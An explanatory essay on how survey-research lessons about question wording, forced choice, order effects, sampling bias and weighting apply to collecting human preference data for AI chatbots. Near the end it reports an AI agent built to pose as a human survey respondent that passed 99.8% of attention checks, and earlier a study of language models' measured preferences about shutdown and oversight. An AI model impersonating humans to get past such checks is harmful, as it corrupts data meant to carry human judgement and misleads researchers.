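Let *s* be the share of annotators who have a preference and *p* the share of those who prefer reply A. If everyone else flips a coin, the expected share of votes for A is

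*sp* + (1 − *s*)/2

Suppose 40% of annotators have a preference and the rest choose at random. If 70% of those with a preference prefer reply A, then A gets 58% of all votes. A still wins, but by a smaller margin than among annotators who have a preference. A developer who needs only the ranking can collect more votes and largely ignore the problem.

The defence fails when people without a preference share a habit. Suppose B is longer, and three-quarters of the annotators without a preference pick the longer reply. A's share falls to 43% and B wins, even though most people with a preference chose A. This error is systematic, so more votes won't remove it. Singhal and colleagues' results on length suggest this is a practical concern.

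Many datasets have only one judgement per comparison, so any averaging happens when the reward model learns from thousands of different prompts. Random answers still tend to cancel out, because nothing in the replies predicts them. But if annotators habitually favour something visible in the replies, such as length or confidence, the model can learn that habit. A habit of picking the left-hand reply does little harm if the interface randomises the order of the replies. Averaging over many people can't help a developer who wants to learn one person's preferences, because that person's unstable answers are all there is to learn from.

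### Repeated items and "no opinion" options

Psychologists routinely measure test-retest reliability, the agreement between a person's answers to the same questions on different occasions. According to Boerstler and colleagues, most AI researchers who survey people's preferences ask only once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers report how often people agreed with each other, but not how often each person agreed with their own earlier answers. The memory study is an exception, but its repeats involved only ten people.

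Repeating items would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat would raise a $5,000 budget by $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge one annotator's consistency. Repeats would not catch an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "polite".

"No opinion" options are also rare, although many datasets allow ties. In the memory study, 148 of 821 usable judgements were "about the same". An annotator who chooses a tie is still giving an opinion, that the two replies are equally good. An annotator who cannot tell whether either of two medical answers is correct needs a different option, such as the "unsure" answer in the safety ratings of 350 conversations.

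Allowing ties can show how much disagreement comes from forcing a choice. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained annotators and members of the public judged 209 pairs of replies and could call the two replies equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group had a preference and the other saw no difference. Without the option to call a tie, some of those cases would have looked like differences in taste.

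Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer "no opinion" as an answer. Jon Krosnick and colleagues found in 2002 that offering it did not make the remaining answers more reliable, and suspected that it let people with real opinions avoid the effort of working them out. Annotators paid by the task would have an even stronger reason to avoid that effort. A developer could reduce the temptation by asking annotators to choose a reply and then say separately whether they had any real basis for the choice. Repeating some items later would show whether the choices they called baseless were the ones that changed.

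## How wording, order and forced choice change answers

An instrument effect is a shift in people's answers caused by the question, its format or its setting rather than by the people themselves. If everyone sees the same question, the shift is a systematic error.

Survey researchers detect instrument effects by writing two versions of a question and giving each to a random half of the sample. Because the halves are otherwise alike, any difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the versions.

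### Forbidding, allowing and agreeing

In 1941 Donald Rugg asked half of an American sample whether the government should forbid public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should allow them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 54% would forbid the speeches but 75% would not allow them. Logically the two percentages should match, since not allowing the speeches means forbidding them. Later experiments gave mixed results, though a meta-analysis found the same pattern overall.

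A likely explanation is that people who are indifferent to such speeches may reject both a ban and a statement of approval, so they count as tolerant in one version and intolerant in the other. *Not forbidding isn't allowing* supports this explanation with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Similarly, an annotator who is indifferent to a crude joke could decline to mark it either "harmful" or "acceptable".

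Holleman and colleagues tested wording on a website that advised voters before the 2014 city elections in Utrecht. Across 31,112 users, they varied the wording of 16 of the site's 30 statements. One statement, for example, had a version about allowing the most polluting cars in the centre and another about banning them. The wording affected answers, mainly among people with less education and less interest in politics. Users had an incentive to answer carefully because they wanted useful advice, but this did not prevent the effect.

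The order of questions matters too. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports a December 2008 experiment in which 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country when they hadn't first been asked about President George W. Bush's performance. Among those who had just answered that question, 88% said they were dissatisfied.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) wrote reversed versions of questions about rumours and political facts. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, while others judged the statement that he had not. They found that this agreement bias inflated estimates of false beliefs by up to 50%.

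Their correction is to average the results from the two versions of the question. Suppose 30% of people call a rumour true, but only 10% call its denial false. If the tendency to agree is equally strong in both versions, it raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, so the best estimate of how many people believe the rumour is the average, 20%.

Another remedy for agreement bias, recommended by Pew, is to have people choose between two opposing statements. Annotators who compare pairs of chatbot replies already choose between two options, so agreement bias should affect their answers less than it affects answers to yes-or-no questions about harm. But this format creates another problem if annotators can't decline to choose.

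### Five designs for one labelling task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layout of a labelling task has similar effects. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task that involved marking hate speech and offensive language in tweets. All five versions used the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets.

| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
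|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Survey researchers would have expected this, since people often tick one or two boxes in a list and skim the rest. Pew generally avoids such lists for that reason. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks.

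The researchers then trained a separate language model on the labels from each design and tested each model on labels from all five. Accuracy varied modestly, from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from their own design than on labels from the others, so they had not simply learned patterns specific to that design.

Majority verdicts on individual tweets also often differed between designs. This is weaker evidence, because only three people judged each tweet in each design, and two groups of three would often disagree even with the same design. The overall percentages are more reliable because they rest on about 9,000 judgements per design.

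The size of such effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the table above, the same swap changes the figure by only 1.4 points, so a developer can't correct for question order using an estimate from someone else's study.

### What the annotator saw before

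The order of the items can matter as well as the order of the questions. In 2024 Jacob Beck and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to flag a tweet the later it appeared in their session. According to Eckman and colleagues, the experiment could not show why. Annotators may have grown tired, or the worst tweets may have made later ones seem mild.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives an example of the second process. One annotator reported tending to give texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones in a row. Similarly, an annotator who has just read five curt replies may find an ordinary one warm.

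It isn't always clear which version of a task gives the right answer. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators labelled texts under a condition designed to draw on their lived experience, while 44 others worked without it. The first group rated harm higher on average (3.12 against 2.78), and their labels varied more. The exercise may have made people exaggerate, or it may have reminded them of harms they would otherwise have missed. The developer has to decide which kind of judgement the dataset should collect.

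### Checking an AI's suggestions

Developers can save money by having a model propose each label and asking a person to confirm or correct it. This risks automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. Similarly, when survey researchers remind people of an answer from a previous interview, people tend to say that it still applies.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half the participants only had to flag errors, and the rest also had to type the correct figures.

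Having to type a correction changed which mistakes people made more than how many. People who had to type one accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for people's characteristics.

The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. People sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. This is worrying for difficult annotation, where a wrong suggestion is likely to look plausible.

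Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the suggestions changed people's answers. A study of hiring did include that comparison. Participants showed little bias when they chose candidates alone, but followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Choosing a job candidate is a judgement between alternatives, like a preference comparison, though it isn't labelling. If annotators see which reply an AI judge prefers, their labels are no longer an independent check on that judge.

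### Paying to save birds

In value elicitation there is usually no correct figure to compare answers with. Economists faced this problem in contingent valuation, where they ask people how much they would pay to protect something that nobody buys or sells, such as a seabird. The method became a legal issue after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, because survey answers could add billions of dollars to a company's liability.

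William Desvousges and colleagues, whose research Exxon funded, asked three groups of people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that a plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists thought that people in such surveys were expressing an attitude in dollars. On this view, respondents cared about birds and named a sum that felt generous, with little thought for how many birds were involved. The $80 is then a sincere answer, but multiplying it by the number of households does not give the value of 2,000 birds.

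Defenders of contingent valuation blamed the way this survey was done. The interviewers approached people in shopping centres. They also described the largest number of birds as only about 2% of the population, so the three plans may have sounded much alike. Many later surveys found that people would pay more to protect more, though often not in proportion. The bird study still shows that people can give precise answers that barely depend on what the researcher is trying to value, but it doesn't discredit the whole method.

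The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) asked a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could use such surveys. One member was Howard Schuman, who had studied people's opinions on obscure bills. In 1993 the panel said that a good survey could be a starting point for assessing damages, and recommended that researchers:

- interview a random sample, preferably in person;
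- have people vote for or against a plan at a stated cost, and not name a price;
- remind them that they would have less to spend on other things;
- let them decline to vote, and ask why they answered as they did;
- pretest the questionnaire;
- show that answers respond to the size of the damage.

A developer could apply the last rule to harm ratings. If annotators rate a reply that endangers one person about the same as a reply that endangers a thousand, the ratings may still show which replies people dislike, but the developer shouldn't use them to estimate how much harm each reply would do.

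### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. Each dilemma offered two outcomes, such as hitting an elderly man or swerving into a girl, with no neutral answer. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the results in *Nature* in 2018, after collecting about 40 million decisions from people around the world. Visitors tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

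In a 2020 reply, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat the lives equally. Most then chose equal treatment for characteristics such as age, sex and social status.

Both results can be accurate. Suppose 60% of people want a car to ignore age, 30% want it to spare the young and 10% want it to spare the old. If the first group has to choose whom to spare and does so at random, the young survive in 60% of decisions and the old in 40%. The 20-point gap correctly shows that more people favour the young than the old, but a reader would probably conclude that most people want cars to consider age, when most want cars to ignore it.

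The equality option may also have attracted people who wanted to look fair or avoid a painful decision. Bigman and Gray asked what rule a car should follow, while the Moral Machine showed particular crashes, so the extra option may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a finding that reverses when people can reject its premise is a poor basis for policy. Preference datasets have the same weakness if annotators must choose between two replies when they would rather reject both.

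### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since asked the public how their models should behave. Anthropic ran its main exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. OpenAI funded ten outside experiments in public input that year, and in 2025 published its own survey about the Model Spec.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 American adults | More than 1,000 people from several countries |
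| What they did | Voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own | Ranked replies to prompts on contested subjects, and explained their choices |
| What the company did with the answers | Wrote a set of principles and trained an experimental model on it | Compared the rankings with the Model Spec and revised some passages |

Anthropic's participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half the ideas in the resulting principles also appeared in Anthropic's own. A model trained on the participants' principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well at mathematics and language understanding. In 2024 Anthropic added a disability rights principle from the exercise to those it used for Claude. OpenAI found that people largely agreed with the Model Spec, but it did not adopt every change that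 participants favoured. It held off on a change concerning political content tailored to particular groups.

The two instruments have different weaknesses. Anthropic's participants could agree, disagree or pass, so people without an opinion did not have to invent one. But agreement bias may have inflated support for the statements. Participants also did not have to make trade-offs, much like people promising money without a budget. They could vote for both an AI that comforts people and one that tells hard truths, without saying which matters more when someone is panicking about a presentation.

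OpenAI's participants had to make that trade-off because they were comparing whole replies. They could also rank only the replies that OpenAI showed them. Offering people a fixed list can change their answers. When Pew asked voters in 2008 which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list of five, but only 35% named it when given no list. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by accepting new statements, and OpenAI by asking for reasons.

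Because the companies used different people, questions and methods, nobody can tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the instrument. To find out, a company would have to split one sample at random, give each half one of the two tasks, and check whether both tasks led to the same rules.

### Measuring what a model prefers

Some researchers now ask language models what they prefer, to study whether AI systems have interests that people should respect. Their findings conflict, but they used different models and questions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) kept the models and questions fixed and changed only the instrument.

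In August 2026 Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations. Three of the five instruments were a forced choice between two outcomes, a prediction of the model's own choice and a question about how much of one outcome was worth another. In the other two, the model collected points until the stated penalty became too high. Hung asked everything five times.

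The analysis separates two ways in which models can differ. A model may rank an outcome unusually high on every instrument, or only on some. The variance from the first kind of difference was 0.0279, and from the second 0.1963. The share that depends on the instrument is therefore

0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6%

Random error alone would produce some apparent dependence. Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument had no effect, and the highest figure among them was 44.2%.

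The 87.6% figure covers only differences between models and leaves out any preference they all share, so it doesn't mean that 87.6% of a model's preferences are artefacts. It also covers only five of the eight models, because the other three gave too few usable answers. One of those three, Anthropic's Claude, refused 18.4% of the scored questions. On some outcomes, differences between models were much more consistent across instruments than average, and on human oversight they were largely consistent.

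The instruments may also have measured different things. Models' forced choices had a correlation of 0.99 with their predictions of those choices, but almost no correlation with one of the points tasks and a negative one with the other. Hung notes that a wording error in the second points task could explain the negative result. Campbell and Fiske would not have taken the 0.99 as strong evidence of a real preference, because the choice and prediction tasks ask nearly the same question in the same format.

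Hung also estimated that asking each question ten times instead of five would raise the results' reliability only from 0.35 to 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1, while using ten instruments instead of five would raise it to 0.52. Developers who collect human preferences might face the same choice between more votes on one interface and fewer votes on several. But Hung's analysis was of language models, and someone would have to repeat it with annotators to find out whether the result holds for people.

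### Testing the question first

Survey organisations try to find instrument effects before they collect their data. In a *pretest*, they test a questionnaire on a small group. In a *cognitive interview*, they ask people how they understood a question and reached an answer. They also randomise the order of items and sometimes give different wordings to different parts of the sample. Pew frequently tests new questions in these ways and publishes the exact wording and order with its results.

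Builders of AI datasets have adopted randomised order most readily, since software makes it easy. The Estonian project gave each annotator the texts in a different order. This spreads the effect of earlier items across the dataset but doesn't remove it. Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next item to label according to which label would most help train the model.

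Pretesting is less established. Eckman and colleagues, in their 2026 course, list pretesting protocols among the things machine learning still lacks. Companies may pretest in private, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2022 paper reports cognitive interviews. Such interviews can reveal problems early, like the guesswork that led OpenAI to drop its question about "potentially harmful" replies. Survey respondents tend not to read instructions or click on definitions, so interviews might also show whether annotators use their long instructions.

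Split wording is still used mostly in experiments such as Kern and colleagues'. Social scientists don't always use it either. Hill and Roberts reviewed 28 studies that surveyed people about false claims, and none had randomly given some people the reverse of a statement.

A developer could spend an afternoon trying all four safeguards on the replies to the nervous speaker. A dozen annotators would explain their choices aloud, and the developer would fix whatever confused them. A larger group would then see the replies in random order, with half choosing the "more helpful" reply and half choosing the one they would rather receive. If the two halves favored different replies, the developer would have to decide which question the dataset should answer before paying for thousands of labels.

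## Sampling: whose answers are collected

A well-worded question still gives a misleading result if the people who answer it differ from the people the researcher wants to know about. Pollsters learned this through public failures.

### The Literary Digest poll

The *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, correctly predicted every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by posting ballots to voters. In 1936 it sent out about 10 million, mostly to people it found in telephone directories and registers of car owners, and voters returned nearly 2.4 million. The final count, reproduced by History Matters, was 1,293,669 for the Republican Alf Landon and 972,897 for President Franklin Roosevelt, and the magazine forecast 54% for Landon and 41% for Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 61% of the vote, and the *Digest* went out of business two years later.

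George Gallup, who had predicted the winner with a far smaller sample, blamed the mailing list. He argued that during the Depression, people with telephones and cars were richer than average and leaned Republican. Textbooks have repeated this explanation ever since.

*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) used Gallup's data to test whether car and telephone owners had favored Landon. In May 1937, Gallup's interviewers asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they had sent it back. After Lusinchi corrected the answers for known biases, 53.9% of people with a car, a telephone or both had backed Roosevelt. But about a third of the Landon supporters on the mailing list had returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of the Roosevelt supporters.

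Of the votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt got 62.5% in the election and 42.9% in the poll, a gap of 19.6 points. Lusinchi estimates that he would have got 56.6% in the poll if everyone on the list had replied. The list therefore caused 5.9 points of the error, and *non-response*, when people don't answer, caused the other 13.7. The political scientist Peverill Squire had used the same Gallup poll in 1988 and attributed more of the error to the list (11 points) than to non-response (7 points).

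Lusinchi's split seems more reliable. Squire used the raw answers, in which 64% of people who had received a ballot claimed to have returned it, although the true figure was 24%. Lusinchi adjusted for this, but had to assume that Gallup's poll exaggerated support for Roosevelt among non-respondents as it did among respondents. Without that assumption, the list would account for only about 2 points and non-response for nearly 18. Non-response appears to be the larger cause either way, although the evidence is what 764 people remembered months later.

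The *Digest*'s own results support this. In three cities it polled between a third and all of the registered voters, and it still found Landon ahead. In Chicago, only one in five of those polled replied.

### Random samples and quotas

Gallup and his rivals used *quota sampling*. They told each interviewer how many men, women, older people and so on to question, and the interviewer chose the individuals. The sample then matched the electorate on those characteristics.

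The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman had already explained why this kind of matching is not enough. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) examined a sample that the Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had taken from the 1921 census before officials destroyed the original forms. They had picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages matched the country's on seven characteristics. The sample matched the country well on those seven but often poorly on others.

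Neyman recommended dividing the population into groups and choosing people at random within each, which statisticians call *stratified random sampling*. Because a random draw takes no account of anyone's opinions or habits, researchers can calculate how large the error is likely to be, even for characteristics they never thought to match. Neyman accepted that hand-picking could sometimes give perfect results, but he attributed these to intuition and luck. He also objected to choosing a few very large districts, which he compared to staking £100 on one bet instead of spreading it over a hundred small ones.

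Random sampling became the standard over the next two decades. *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling* (Brewer, 2014) reports that Richard Royall and others challenged it in the 1970s. They argued that a good statistical model of the population could justify conclusions from a non-random sample. Brewer thinks both approaches are useful. But conclusions from such a model are only as reliable as its assumptions, and anyone who relies on volunteers has to make such assumptions.

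Quotas failed publicly in 1948, when Gallup, Elmo Roper and Archibald Crossley all used them and wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* puts their forecasts at 50–53% for Dewey and 38–45% for Truman. Truman won 50% to 45%. Interviewers could fill their quotas with whoever was easiest to approach, and those people may have been more Republican than others of the same age and sex. But the pollsters had stopped interviewing well before election day, so some of the error may have come from voters who changed their minds late.

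A company that balances its annotators by age and sex, and then accepts whoever signs up, is using quotas.

### How much a biased sample is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the damage. It gives the difference between the average answer in a sample and the average in the whole population:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of the population that answers, and *σ* is the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how widely they vary. *ρ* is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer is or would be. If people who like warm replies are more likely to become annotators, *ρ* is positive and the sample overstates how much the population likes warmth. The formula is exact however the researcher obtained the sample, as long as people's recorded answers are true.

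Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a million people prefer the warm reply for the nervous speaker. The true share is 50%. Ten thousand people answer, and *ρ* is 0.05.

1. The share who answer is *f* = 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01, so √((1 − *f*)/*f*) = √99 ≈ 9.95.
2. For an even split between two answers, *σ* = 0.5.
3. The error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25, so the developer finds that 75% prefer the warm reply.

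A random sample of only four people would typically miss by about as much. Meng calls this the effective sample size, and for large populations it is approximately

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*² = (1/99) × 400 ≈ 4

A correlation of 0.05 is about half the maximum possible when 1% of people answer and opinion is evenly split, as Meng shows. In the example, people who like warmth are three times as likely to answer as people who like bluntness. Even if *ρ* were 0.005, making them only about 10% more likely to answer, the 10,000 answers would be worth only about 400 random ones. By the same reasoning, the 2.3 million votes in the *Digest*'s final count were worth about six random ones.

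Collecting more answers in the same way doesn't help much. If the developer recruited 20,000 people and those who like warmth were still three times as likely to join, the result would still be 75%, but it would look more trustworthy because the usual margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. The developer also can't calculate *ρ* from the sample, because that requires knowing something about the people who didn't answer. Elections are useful to pollsters partly because they reveal the right answer afterwards.

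### The vaccine surveys

Covid vaccination gave statisticians another rare chance to compare surveys with official records. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) checked three surveys of American adults against figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Survey | Answers | How it found people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
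|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to a random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a round | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with contact details on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 a round | A standing panel, which Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses | 4 points |

In April 2021 the Facebook survey's effective sample size for the national vaccination rate was below 10. Both large surveys invited people at random, but, as with the *Digest*, most never replied. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Education can't fully explain the error, because the Census Bureau adjusted for it and its estimate was still off by 14 points.

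The survey's designers objected to this verdict. In *Big data, big problems*, a response to an earlier draft, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) wrote that they had built the survey to detect local outbreaks and follow trends, and that a steady bias does little harm to either. They showed that by early May the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate in nearly the official order. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well that summer. They also pointed out that Meng's formula attributes the whole error to the choice of respondents, although some of it may have come from people wrongly saying they were vaccinated.

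This is a good defence of using the survey to rank states, but a poor defence of using it to estimate the national rate, which its operators had also published. The bias also changed over time, with the error growing from a few points in January to 17 points in May.

Surveys in other countries had similar errors. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the Facebook-based survey, with about 25,000 answers a week, was off by 37 points on average, while a survey a tenth of that size was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official figures and found a median error of 9.8 points.

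When developers use preference data to rank two models, a shared bias will cancel out, as with the states, if it affects both models equally. But a pool of annotators who like warmth will favour the warmer model, so the ranking itself can be wrong.

### Whose opinions the early chatbots gave

Nobody has official records of what people want from a chatbot, so researchers have looked for sampling bias indirectly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American polls. They scored how closely each model's distribution of answers matched those of the public and of 60 demographic groups, with 1 being a perfect match.

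All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback resembled liberal, educated and well-off Americans more than other groups. All the models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. Santurkar and colleagues noted that InstructGPT's annotators were mostly young and educated, and that almost none were over 65.

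Annotators passing on their politics does not fully explain the scores. OpenAI's original model, davinci, scored 0.772 for very conservative people and 0.768 for very liberal ones. The later text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. It matched both groups less well than davinci did, and the drop was larger for conservatives. One reason is that it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people within real groups disagree. For example, it expressed over 99% approval of President Joe Biden, which does not match how liberals as a group answered.

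Santurkar and colleagues also warn that their results cannot be used to identify the annotators, because OpenAI has not published the data or described the workforce behind its commercial models. The company's written instructions could have had the same effect as the annotators' own views. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. The method is still useful for checking a new model. A chatbot that matched the public exactly would also repeat its prejudices, and Santurkar and colleagues did not want developers to treat a perfect match as the goal.

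### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two later projects chose their participants much more deliberately. PRISM, released in 2024 by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, recruited people through Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online studies. They were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. One part of the sample matched the British census on age, sex and ethnicity, and another matched the American census. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, so other researchers can see who preferred what.

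Kirk and colleagues used the data to simulate letting only some participants choose a chatbot for everyone. The choice of participants could change which model won, and people outside the chosen group could end up with a model they liked less. PRISM's own participants had to speak English and sign up to Prolific, and most countries outside Britain and the United States contributed few participants. The two census-matched samples are quota samples, so, like Gini and Galvani's districts, they can differ from the population in characteristics that weren't matched.

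In 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere published Community Alignment, a dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They had first surveyed 15,000 people in the same countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models.

This exposed a problem in how replies are sampled, which better recruitment of annotators cannot solve. If every reply takes the same view, annotators who disagree with it cannot show it, however well they represent the public. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of replies with contrasting values, and reward models then learned the differences between people better.

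### Volunteers and AI agents

Prolific and similar companies run opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for paid tasks. In their course for pollsters, Eckman and colleagues report that crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, to have lower incomes, and to spend more time at home and alone. People who spend more time alone may prefer warmer chatbots, though this is only a guess. If so, balancing a panel by age and sex would not correct the resulting bias.

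The evidence on opt-in panels is mixed. In 2016 Pew compared several of them with its own randomly recruited panel on 20 questions with known answers. Pew's panel was wrong by 7.8 percentage points on average, and four of the opt-in samples did better, the best with an average error of 5.8 points. When Pew repeated the comparison in 2023 with different panels and questions, the average error was 2.6 points for the randomly recruited samples and 5.8 for the opt-in ones.

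Some opt-in respondents do not answer honestly. In another Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. The problem may be smaller in preference data, because annotation companies often screen their workers more carefully than survey panels do. Outsiders can't check, because the companies rarely publish tests like Pew's.

A newer concern is that some respondents may not be people. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that took surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and background. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless people and bots. This doesn't show how many respondents use such agents, but a small 2023 experiment suggests that some online workers are willing to use AI for their tasks. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues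 estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers they recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model to complete a summarising task.

AI agents answering in place of human annotators would harm a preference dataset more than a skewed sample of people would. The agents' choices would be recorded as human ones, and a developer who had paid for human judgement as a check on AI feedback would get more AI feedback. Comparing annotators with each other may not reveal the problem, because agents that run on the same model will tend to agree.

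### Weighting

Survey researchers rarely get the sample they wanted, so they correct it by *weighting*, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators are under 40, but only half of the population is. If 70% of the younger annotators and 40% of the older ones prefer the warm reply, it gets 64% of the unweighted vote. Counting each younger annotator as 0.625 of a person and each older one as 2.5 means each group makes up half the total, and the result falls to 55%.

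The correction makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on the answers of 20 older people. Under the usual formula, the 100 weighted answers give about the same precision as 64 unweighted ones. The correction also assumes that older annotators think like older people who never became annotators.

To adjust for several characteristics at once, researchers often use *raking*, which adjusts the weights for age, then for education, and so on, repeating the cycle until all the totals match the census. Another method estimates how likely each kind of person was to join the sample and gives more weight to people who were less likely to join. A third, *multilevel regression and poststratification*, uses a statistical model to estimate the answer in each small group, such as women over 60 with a degree, and averages these estimates in proportion to each group's size in the population.

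The *Digest* could have used weighting, because it had asked people how they voted in 1932. An exercise from the online textbook publisher Runestone Academy reweights the ballots so that the 1932 votes match the actual result. This raises Roosevelt's share of the two-candidate vote from 42.9% to 49.7%. Applying the same method state by state gives him 276 electoral votes, enough to win the election. His reweighted share is still nearly 13 points too low, probably because, among people who had voted the same way in 1932, those who now supported Landon were more eager to reply.

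Builders of AI datasets typically don't weight their data, according to Eckman and colleagues. One reason is that a survey puts every question to the whole sample, while an annotation project may get only about three judgements on each of thousands of items. If no older person judged an item, weighting can't supply older people's views on it.

Eckman and other researchers proposed a partial solution called Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR, which copies labels from underrepresented annotators before training. They tested it in a simulation based on 3,000 tweets, each with 15 real judgements of whether it was offensive. They used these judgements to generate labels from two imaginary types of annotator, A and B, who each made up half of the population. The two types differed in how readily they called a tweet offensive.

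| Training data | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, fewer labels | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, same number of labels | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

Models trained on the unbalanced data were poorly calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match the share of the population that would find a tweet offensive. PAIR reduced this bias without new labels. Comparing the two unbalanced datasets is also useful, because the second has as many labels as the representative one but still has the wrong mixture.

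The simulation shows that the method works when the researchers know each annotator's type and the types differ. With real annotators, a developer would probably have to use details such as age and education instead. Orlikowski and colleagues found that such details barely help to predict how a new person will rate a text. If that is generally true, having too many young graduates in the pool may do less damage than critics fear, and copying older annotators' labels to compensate will do little good. The remaining bias would come from traits that vendors don't record, such as a liking for chatbots.

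### When a cross-section is the wrong sample

Many annotation tasks do not need a representative sample. If a chatbot tells the nervous speaker how much of a beta blocker to take, three pharmacists would judge the dose much better than a random sample of the public. A company that wants its model to follow a written policy needs annotators who understand the policy. In Coyne's terms, such annotators are an extension of the designers, and a representative sample of the public would only add noise.

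This objection also has a technical version. Pollsters include each group in proportion to its size, but a model that has to predict judgements may learn more about a small group if the dataset contains many of its members. Neyman allowed for this in 1934, when he wrote that researchers who want to know how one quantity depends on another, such as how income depends on age, may do better to choose people deliberately so that the second quantity varies widely.

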